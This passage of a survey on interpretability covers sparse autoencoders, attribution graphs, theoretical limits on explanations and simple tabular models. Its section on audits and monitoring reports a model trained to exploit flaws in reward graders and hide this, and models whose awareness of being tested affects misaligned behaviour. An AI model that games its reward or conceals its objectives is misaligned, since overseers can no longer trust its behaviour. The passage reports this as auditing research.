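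The resulting dictionary is unlabelled. To label a latent, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and have a language model write a description. They can then test the latent by changing its value. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to encode x, set the chosen latent to a new value α, decode, and add back the reconstruction error x − x̂. This adds (α − z_j) times the latent's direction to x, where z_j is the latent's old value, and changes nothing else, including whatever the SAE failed to capture. A successful edit therefore shows that this one direction matters, even if the rest of the dictionary is poor.

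An SAE can lower its loss by learning latents that don't match the model's own features. In the earlier example with three features in two dimensions, "French" had the direction (1, 0) and "question" had (−0.5, 0.87). The activation for a French question is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. An SAE with a latent for each feature would need two latents at value 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with one latent for "French question" would reconstruct the activation just as well with a penalty of only λ. If most French texts in the training data are questions, the merged latent gives a lower loss.

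Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a related problem that appears in practice. A latent for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because a more specific latent for "lion" activates instead. The description "starts with L" would then look right on most words but be wrong on "lion".

### Whether SAEs find the model's own features

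If a network had one true list of features and SAEs recovered it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with a partner in the other, choosing the matches that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

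Only 30% of latents were shared in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents had good descriptions, so a single SAE can miss features that people would find meaningful. The result depends partly on the SAE's design, because older SAEs that use the loss above agreed more often than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a list of the features the model uses.

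Small dictionaries are far more stable. Venhoff and colleagues retrained one of their reasoning SAEs, with only 15 latents, using five different seeds, and 93.3% of the latents matched on average.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer an explanation that preserves part of the original hope. They argue that if a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features, an SAE of limited size should recover the most common ones first, and a larger SAE should keep those and add rarer ones. A merged feature is efficient only while its parts nearly always occur together. Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents the word "sidewalktree", which becomes unhelpful once they need to describe a tree on its own.

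They tested this on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. For Google's Gemini embedding model, they trained SAEs of three sizes with two seeds each:

| Latents in the SAE | Latents active at once | Latents matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) |

As dictionaries grow, the share of latents that are stable falls, but the number rises. About 70% of the latents in a 4,096-latent SAE had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Common features were more likely to persist. These percentages can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's, because Peng and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match. The largest SAE in the table could also use twice as many latents at once, and Paulo and Belrose found that this alone lowers agreement. Nobody has run the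 same tests on the hidden states of a chatbot.

Together, these studies suggest that SAEs find common features fairly reliably but rare ones much less reliably. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where a researcher may be looking for behavior that occurs only once in a million texts.

Agreement between two SAEs doesn't prove that either is right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from features they had chosen. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, made about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When a few features were common and most were rare, as researchers see in practice, all four SAE designs captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of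 the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of the features it learns are wrong.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, another SAE design, recovered 3 out of 3,200. The choice of design can therefore greatly affect how many features an SAE recovers, but nobody can check which design is working in a real model because its true features are unknown.

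The team compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One version had random decoder directions that stayed fixed throughout training, and another had a random, fixed encoder. A "soft-frozen" version started with random decoder directions and let training move them only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting directions. If the usual tests measure real features, ordinary SAEs should score much better on them.

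The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to ordinary SAEs on every measure. Language models given a latent's description correctly predicted whether it would fire on a text 88% of the time, compared with 90% for ordinary SAEs. On RAVEL, the soft-frozen SAEs scored about 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. This may be partly because RAVEL trains a program to choose which latents to copy, and with 73,728 to choose from, the program can often find a combination that works.

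The soft-frozen SAEs are less random than they sound, though, because their directions still have plenty of room to learn. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any particular feature, and turning it 37 degrees towards that feature can raise this to about 0.6. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. With decoder directions fixed at random, one type of SAE captured 58% of the variation, compared with 85% for the ordinary version, and another type scored 0.57–0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72–0.74. But SAEs with random decoders sometimes equalled the ordinary ones, at 0.70, when the test was to identify a concept from a single latent.

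SAEs learn something from the activations, but several popular tests barely detect it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs.

### SAEs against simpler methods on practical tasks

Another way to judge SAEs is by whether they help with a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained some probes on raw activations and others on the SAE latents that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples.

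The team expected SAEs to help most when data is poor, because a few meaningful latents should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers. They cut the training data to as few as 2 examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested on texts unlike the training texts, for instance in another language. For normal conditions, scarce data and imbalanced answers, they simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options gave no consistent improvement. Under normal conditions, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse overall than without that option. With flipped labels or unfamiliar texts, where validation data is misleading, ordinary probes also did better in a direct comparison.

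SAEs also did badly at detection and steering in *AxBench*. For detection, a latent chosen by its published label scored 0.695, against 0.940 for a probe. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the SAE score to 0.917, which suggests that bad latent labels were much of the problem. But the steering score stayed at about 0.16, compared with 0.894 for prompting and 0.615 for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights.

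Jørgensen and Hansen's paper is a partial rebuttal. They labelled latents with tags people put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best latent-tag matches from each forum. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. On several forums, steering then came close to LoRA's score but remained behind prompting. Prompting also scored higher with these labels, so the new concepts were probably easier. Because the method keeps only the best-matched latents, it shows that SAEs contain some features that are good for steering, but not that a typical latent is. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it more for testing labels than for use in products.

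### Attribution graphs

SAEs describe what a model represents at one point in its computation. Attribution graphs are meant to show how one feature leads to another. They use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input, and so stand in for that step of the computation.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built the graphs at Anthropic with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. If x^ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

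a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ · x^ℓ)

where JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) · a¹ + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) · a^ℓ

As with an SAE, training minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty for using many features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

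Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder's predictions gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To leave out easy prompts, the test used only those that the original model got right with at most 80% confidence. On the other half, the transcoder had lost or distorted something that the answer depended on.

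To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these losses by adding back, as a constant, any difference between the transcoder's prediction and the real MLP output. They also hold the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. The resulting model is simple enough to trace exactly. If feature s has activation a_s and is connected to feature t with weight w, it contributes a_s × w to t's input, and the contributions add up to the whole input. For example, a "Digital" feature with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 would contribute 2 to a feature for saying "D". The program draws each contribution as an arrow and removes weak ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, and researchers group them by hand.

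The added constants make the repaired model's output exactly match the original's on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. The constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. If the real MLP output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error node supplies the missing 3, but the graph cannot show what caused that 3. If 20% of every feature's input came from error nodes, tracing an effect back through five steps would account for only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of it. The constants are also specific to one prompt, so a graph may not describe what happens when the prompt changes.

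Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph also can't show why the model moved information from one word to another, only what information it moved. When the test model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. The team suspects that "National" acts mainly through attention, which the method doesn't explain.

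The strongest evidence for the graphs comes from interventions on the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path computing the last digit and others estimating the size of the answer. The researchers reversed the activations of the features for the final 6. This weakened the last-digit path but left the size estimates mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Other tests also matched the graphs in general direction, with some deviations. The researchers kept attention fixed in these experiments too, so the tests couldn't reveal errors from leaving attention out.

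Only about 25% of prompts gave a satisfying insight, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of Anthropic's work. Anthropic has since released an open-source library for making the graphs. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

### Audits and monitoring

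A partial explanation may be enough to find a particular problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

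The experiment doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because the documents used to plant it describe it openly. Still, the auditors' answers could be checked against the planted objective, which is a harder test than producing a plausible description.

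Developers now also use these methods on models they release. The safety report, or system card, that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 describes researchers suppressing internal representations linked to the model's awareness that it was being tested. This sometimes increased misaligned behaviour, so the representations affected what the model did. Anthropic also used such methods to monitor Claude Opus 4.8 for grader awareness. The monitor flagged 5% of training episodes, but that figure doesn't show how many cases it missed or how much of the model's reasoning anyone understood.

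As these examples show, the main advantage of post hoc work is that it applies to the most capable models as they exist. A developer can look for a problem without first retraining the model under new constraints or accepting a weaker one. An explanation can also be tested without covering the whole model. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 leaves out most of what the model does, but it led to predictions about that sum, and experiments could confirm some of them and refute another.

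### Judging tools by their usefulness

The disappointing results of 2025 led some researchers to change what they ask of interpretability. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs improve understanding, they should outperform the best simple alternatives on some real task that is hard to fake. Researchers can easily improve measures such as reconstruction error without learning anything more about the model. Several early successes for SAEs had come from comparisons with only weak alternatives. When the team examined claims that SAEs are good at exposing faulty datasets, for example, they got similar results with ordinary probes.

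In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, a co-author of that paper, adopted a broader version of this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and proposed starting from a concrete safety problem, trying the simplest method first, and measuring progress on tasks where success is visible. Under this approach, a probe that detects deception is useful even if nobody can explain the circuit behind it.

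Other researchers still pursue fuller explanations. Goodfire, for instance, tries to interpret a large model's ordinary parts without SAEs by describing single neurons.

A tool's usefulness is a good reason to use it, but weak evidence that its explanation is true. The word-counting classifier in *AxBench* was useful for detecting concepts even though it contained no information about the model. The choice of tasks can also favour one kind of tool. Probes need someone to name the concept and supply examples, while SAEs don't, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark made of known concepts doesn't measure this advantage. A fairer test would have teams search for something researchers haven't thought of, as in the hidden-objective audit, with some teams given SAEs and others given everything except SAEs.

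## What theory says about finding and checking explanations

A post hoc tool may do badly in an experiment because the tool is weak or because no tool could do the task. Mathematical results can help to tell these cases apart. They address whether a network has one correct explanation, how much computation it takes to find one, and whether an explanation can support a proof about the network's behaviour. Most of these results concern small or idealised networks, so whether they apply to other networks depends on their assumptions.

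### Whether there is one correct explanation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of several circuits passing the same test. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A researcher tests a proposed circuit by setting every part outside it to 0. The circuit {A} passes because the output still equals X when B is 0. {B} passes for the same reason, and so does {A, B}.

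Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle the matter, because {A} and {B} are the same size. Interventions on single parts do. The table shows the outputs when X is 1:

| Intervention | Network | Circuit {A} | Circuit {B} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the network every time. Researchers call an explanation non-identifiable when other explanations fit the evidence equally well, and identifiability depends on which tests they run.

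Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in trained networks, using simple Boolean functions, which take yes-or-no inputs, and networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that they found several circuits with zero error, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under intervention.

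A single circuit can have two interpretations. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of a and b is true" with two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), and the output h₁ − 2h₂. One researcher might describe h₁ as "a or b", since it is positive when either is true, and another as a count of the true inputs. If an output above 0.5 means yes, both descriptions predict the network's answer however someone swaps activations between inputs. They differ only on the size of the output. When a swap gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, the output is 2, which follows from the count but not from "a or b".

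Larger networks may have more alternative explanations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour, and attributes this to superposition. The proof relies on counting subsets of connections. A hundred connections have about 10³⁰ subsets, but the subsets' total contributions fall within a limited range, so many totals are nearly equal. Two subsets with nearly equal totals give the same prediction if the correct token leads by more than the difference between them. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not that a search would find them.

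*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured the problem in pre-trained language models from three families by testing every subset of the neuron groups that a researcher would report. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Under the counting argument alone, alternatives should be more common when the model is confident, since a bigger lead leaves more room for differences. The number of alternatives therefore probably also depends on the test.

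Alternative circuits matter less if they carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that they often do. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Two researchers who find different circuits may therefore disagree only about which parts to list, or they may disagree about how the model works.

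A points score avoids most of this because the lender knows exactly which terms it adds up. But the score is only one member of the Rashomon set, the models in its class whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best. It explains the lender's decisions, but it is not the only reasonable account of who repays. A large network built around readable parts usually computes those parts with ordinary layers, whose circuits can be as ambiguous as any others.

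### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers need an alignment map to show that a network implements an algorithm. The map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. A simple algorithm for this records whether the giver was introduced first or second, and answers with the other name. Researchers copy the activations that supposedly hold this variable from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another, and check whether the model gives the name that the algorithm predicts.

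Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction of this kind, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. The theorem has four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
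- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The second assumption explains why the result is possible. If every text produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. It can recover the text from the activations, apply the algorithm and select new activations that lead to the required answer, in which case the algorithm is in the map rather than in the network.

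Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. On the recipient task, the most flexible maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on a fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. The flexible maps also failed when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data.

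Researchers therefore have two practical but incomplete safeguards: they can keep the map simple and test it on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues favour the linear account of this task but admit they can't formally justify that preference. A linear map will also miss any information the network stores non-linearly.

The theorem also covers designed networks that meet its assumptions, but a strict concept bottleneck breaks the assumption that different inputs produce different activations. In this design, the prediction passes through a layer of human-named concepts. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, the layer has only about a million possible states, so many texts must share one. Adding a residual channel, which carries information that the concepts don't capture, can make the activations distinct again. The designer still fixes in advance which number stands for which concept, so nobody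 has to search for a map, but experiments are needed to test whether each number means what its name suggests.

### What attribution scores leave open

Feature attribution methods give each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. Two popular ones, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are "complete", which means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline input.

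Suppose a lender's network uses only the applicant's debt. It predicts a 60% chance of repayment at the baseline of no debt, and 40% at $20,000. Completeness then fixes the score for debt at −20 percentage points, whatever the network predicts for amounts in between. For a debt of $15,000, one network might predict 45% and another 35%. The score would be the same for both, so an applicant who owes $20,000 can't learn from it whether paying off $5,000 would help.

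In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks. It affects tasks such as spotting spurious features and advising people how to get a different decision. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the task first, after which simply running the model many times may work better. In the example, the lender could run the network with a debt of $15,000.

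A points score is too simple for this problem to arise. Each $10,000 of debt lowers the score by one point, however much debt the applicant already has, so the attribution shows what a small change would do. Neural networks built to be interpretable generally belong to rich classes, and the theorem applies if someone explains them with these methods.

### How hard explanations are to compute

Even when a question about a model has a definite answer, finding it can take too long. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs: free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees; perceptrons, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, as a points score does; and multilayer networks, which are ordinary neural networks with ReLUs.

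The comparison uses standard classes from complexity theory:

- **P:** a computer can always find the answer in a time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.
- **NP:** a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take much longer.
- **coNP:** a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample.
- **Σ₂ᵖ:** even checking a proposed solution can be a coNP problem.
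- **#P:** the task is to count the solutions.

A problem is complete for a class if it is at least as hard as everything else in the class.

| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs alter it? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs guarantee it, whatever the others are? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Do any k inputs guarantee it? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
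| With these inputs fixed, how many cases get a yes? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Questions about a perceptron's decisions are easy to answer because each input has a fixed effect on the score. To find the fewest answers that a rejected loan applicant must change to be approved, a lender can rank the possible changes by the points they add and take the largest first. In a multilayer network, the effect of changing one answer can depend on the others, so the lender may have to check combinations of changes, and there are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 answers out of 50.

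These results support Rudin's preference for simple models, with some exceptions. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision is NP-complete even for decision trees, and counting is #P-complete even for perceptrons. But Barceló and colleagues show that counting becomes manageable when a perceptron's weights are small whole numbers, as in a points score. If 50 yes/no questions are each worth between −3 and 3 points, the score can take at most 301 values. A program can go through the questions one at a time and tally how many sets of answers lead to each total, without listing all 2⁵⁰ sets.

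*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) shows that many of the searches researchers would like to run for circuits inside multilayer networks are intractable in the worst case, even in shallow networks. These include the search for the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, is tractable. A researcher can put the neurons in any order and use binary search to find a point where switching off one more breaks the behaviour. With 1,000 neurons this takes about 10 tests, but the circuit may still include hundreds of unnecessary neurons.

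Removing unnecessary parts one by one doesn't guarantee a minimal circuit. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing either one changes the answer, so the search keeps both, even though removing them together would change nothing. Niels and Iván show in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can pass published tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality while a smaller circuit also passes them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) avoids such errors by using verifiers, which are programs that prove properties of neural networks, but the method works only on networks the verifiers can handle.

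All the hardness results rest on standard unproved assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, and they describe the worst case. Researchers typically prove that a question about networks is hard by showing how to build a network that encodes a known hard problem. Training may rarely produce such networks. Programs called SAT solvers often solve large practical cases of NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them for some circuit searches. But nobody has shown that trained language models are easy cases.

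Designing a model to be interpretable avoids these limits only if the design rules out the hard cases. A points score rules them out for most of the questions in the table. A network with fewer connections or with labelled parts is still a multilayer network, so the worst-case results may still apply to it. Barceló and colleagues show that, for networks with limited-precision weights and under a further unproved assumption, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6.

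### Proofs based on explanations

An explanation could also help to guarantee a model's performance. Running a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but most models have far too many possible inputs. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to treat many inputs as one case and write a shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 transformers, trained with different random seeds to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head, no MLP and a hidden state of 32 numbers. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

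The team found that the attention head focuses on large numbers and copies them to the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the sequence 10, 12, 11, 5, the numbers therefore receive roughly 6%, 73%, 21% and 0% of the attention.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Gross and colleagues proved that they only needed to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on the relevant sequences of this kind, it is also right on the mixtures of them. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation, for instance by treating all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assuming the most harmful member. The team tried 102 strategies in all. The table gives average results for four of them:

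| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group small numbers together | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are the same in every row, so the guarantee falls only because the shorter proofs account for less of what the models do. A proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. Suppose a model has 100 small unexplained effects, each raising or lowering a logit by 0.1. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. When the right answer leads by 5, they almost never change the model's answer, yet a worst-case proof fails. Some of the team's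 cruder proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%. Explanations that fit a model better gave stronger guarantees for proofs of the same length, which is why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations on accuracy and simplicity together.

Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) cites Yip and colleagues (2024) on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025) on a wider family of algebraic tasks. Wu and colleagues found that a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee without lengthening the proof.

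*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* itself tries to avoid writing each proof by hand. It uses crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but describe several layers with one set of latents, on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. If e is the error limit at one layer, the limit at the next is

K × e + t

where K is the most that the next layer can magnify an error and t is the new error made there. If K is 2 and t is 0.1 at every layer, the limit is 0.1 after one layer and about 102 after ten. The paper's guarantees are informative within a single MLP layer but say nothing useful about the whole model. Much of the new error comes from interactions between features, so the team trained crosscoders with a penalty on them. In the layer it examined, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's benefit, compared with 10%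 before.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a narrower result, a limit on how far an SAE or transcoder can differ from the part of the model it replaces. The limit holds across a range of activations that includes those from paraphrased inputs. Training an SAE with verification in mind made the limit much tighter. Current verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through an entire language model, so Ladner and Althoff have to check each layer separately.

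Proofs can be much shorter when the design limits what a model can do. The lender's constraint on debt, for example, can be proved for every applicant without running the network. A language model with a residual channel is harder, because a proof has to allow for the worst the channel could contribute. With either approach, the proof also needs a formal definition of correct behaviour. That is simple for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but there is no agreed formal definition of an honest or harmless answer.

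## Simple models for tabular data

Tabular data has a row for each case and a column for each variable, such as an applicant's debt or a patient's age. People know what these variables mean, so they can understand a model that combines a few of them in a simple way. Scoring systems, sparse decision trees and generalised additive models all do this, and researchers have made them much more accurate in the past decade.

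### Scoring systems and sparse trees

A scoring system is a linear model with few terms and small whole-number weights, like the lender's points score. Hospitals use one called 2HELPS2B to estimate a patient's risk of seizures. It gives one point for each of five findings and two points for a sixth, and a doctor looks up the total in a short table of risks.

Whole-number weights are easy to add up but hard to choose well. Rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model can lose important information. For example, three weights of 0.4 would all round to zero, although together they add 1.2 to the score. Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin therefore developed algorithms that search directly for the best whole-number weights, which takes much more computation than fitting a model and rounding.

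A sparse decision tree has only a few yes-or-no questions. Programs usually build one greedily, picking the question that best separates the outcomes and then doing the same within each branch. This can miss questions that help only in combination. Suppose loan applicants repay only if they own a home or are under 30, but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. Either question alone leaves a 50% repayment rate in both branches, so neither improves the prediction on its own, though together they predict repayment perfectly.

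GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) avoids this by looking for the tree with the lowest value of

share of cases wrong + λ × number of leaves

where a leaf is an end point of the tree. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of cases. The program saves time by skipping whole families of trees once it has shown that none of them can beat the best tree so far.

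### Additive models

A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each variable its own curve:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

The intercept β₀ is the same for every case, and each function f_j depends on one variable, so people can plot it as a graph. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. The applicant from the earlier examples might get these values:

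| Part of the model | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | −0.2 |
| Payment record | no missed payments | +0.9 |
| Time in job | 2 years | −0.3 |
| Debt | $20,000 | −0.6 |
| Score | | −0.2 |

The sigmoid of −0.2 is about 0.45, so the model gives a 45% chance of repayment and the lender refuses. Suppose the debt curve is +0.2 at $10,000 and −0.5 at zero, the same quirk as in the earlier neural network. Paying off half the debt would raise the score to 0.6 and the chance of repayment to 65%. Paying off all of it would raise the chance to only 48%, and the lender would still refuse. Anyone who looks at the debt curve can see this quirk, which was hidden in the network's weights.

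An explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of GAM developed at Microsoft, learns its curves through many small corrections. All the curves start flat. The training program takes one variable and fits a very small decision tree, using that variable alone, to the errors in the current predictions. It adds a small fraction of the tree's correction, often 1–5%, to the variable's curve, then repeats this with the next variable. It cycles through all the variables hundreds or thousands of times. If the model underestimates repayment by people who owe about $10,000, the debt curve rises slightly there on each round until the error has mostly gone. Since each tree uses only one variable, all the trees for debt add up to a single debt curve.

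Readable curves can expose dangerous patterns in the data. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an additive model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma because, in the data, hospitals had given them more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Doctors could see the asthma term and remove it. A black-box model trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

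### Interactions and correlated variables

A purely additive model can't represent an interaction, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, if debt matters only for people in new jobs, no single debt curve is right for everyone. An EBM can add functions of two variables, which people can view as heat maps. Twenty variables form 190 pairs, so the program ranks the pairs and keeps only a few.

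Each heat map makes the model harder to read, because the debt curve no longer shows the whole effect of debt. There is also more than one way to divide an effect between a curve and a map. The lender could raise the debt curve by 0.3 at $20,000 and lower every $20,000 cell in the map of debt and job length by 0.3. No prediction would change, but the curve would look different. Developers can settle on one division by adopting a convention, such as requiring each map to average zero along every row and column.

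Correlated variables cause a similar problem even without interactions. Suppose most applicants have lived at their address for about as long as they have had their job. If ten years at the same address and job raises the score by 1, the model could assign all of this to the job, half to each variable, or +3 to the job and −2 to the address, and its predictions would be nearly the same. An EBM tends to split the effect between the variables because it learns in small steps, cycling through them in turn, so each curve makes its variable look about half as important. The curves still give the exact arithmetic behind each decision, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if an applicant moved house but kept the same job.

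### Why a simple model may be accurate enough

Rudin and colleagues write that people might find it "absolutely magical" that simple, accurate models exist for so many real data sets. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, try to explain why. Their argument starts from the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime:

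Rashomon set = all models f in the class F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Here L is the loss, f* is the best model in the class and θ is the chosen margin. If the best model is wrong on 20% of cases and θ is 5 percentage points, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong on at most 25%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

The simplest version of the argument uses probability. Suppose the class has 100,000 models, of which 1% are in the set and 500 are simple. If the simple models are scattered at random through the class, the chance that none of them is in the set is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The lender can therefore expect, before searching, that a good simple model exists.

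Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that random scattering is an artificial assumption, and their measurements show that it can't explain what happens in practice. They estimated Rashomon ratios for decision trees on 38 data sets, with a 5-point margin. Even the ratios they call large were only about 10⁻³⁷%, so a random sample of a trillion trees would almost certainly contain no good one. Simple models must therefore be far more likely to be good than randomly chosen ones.

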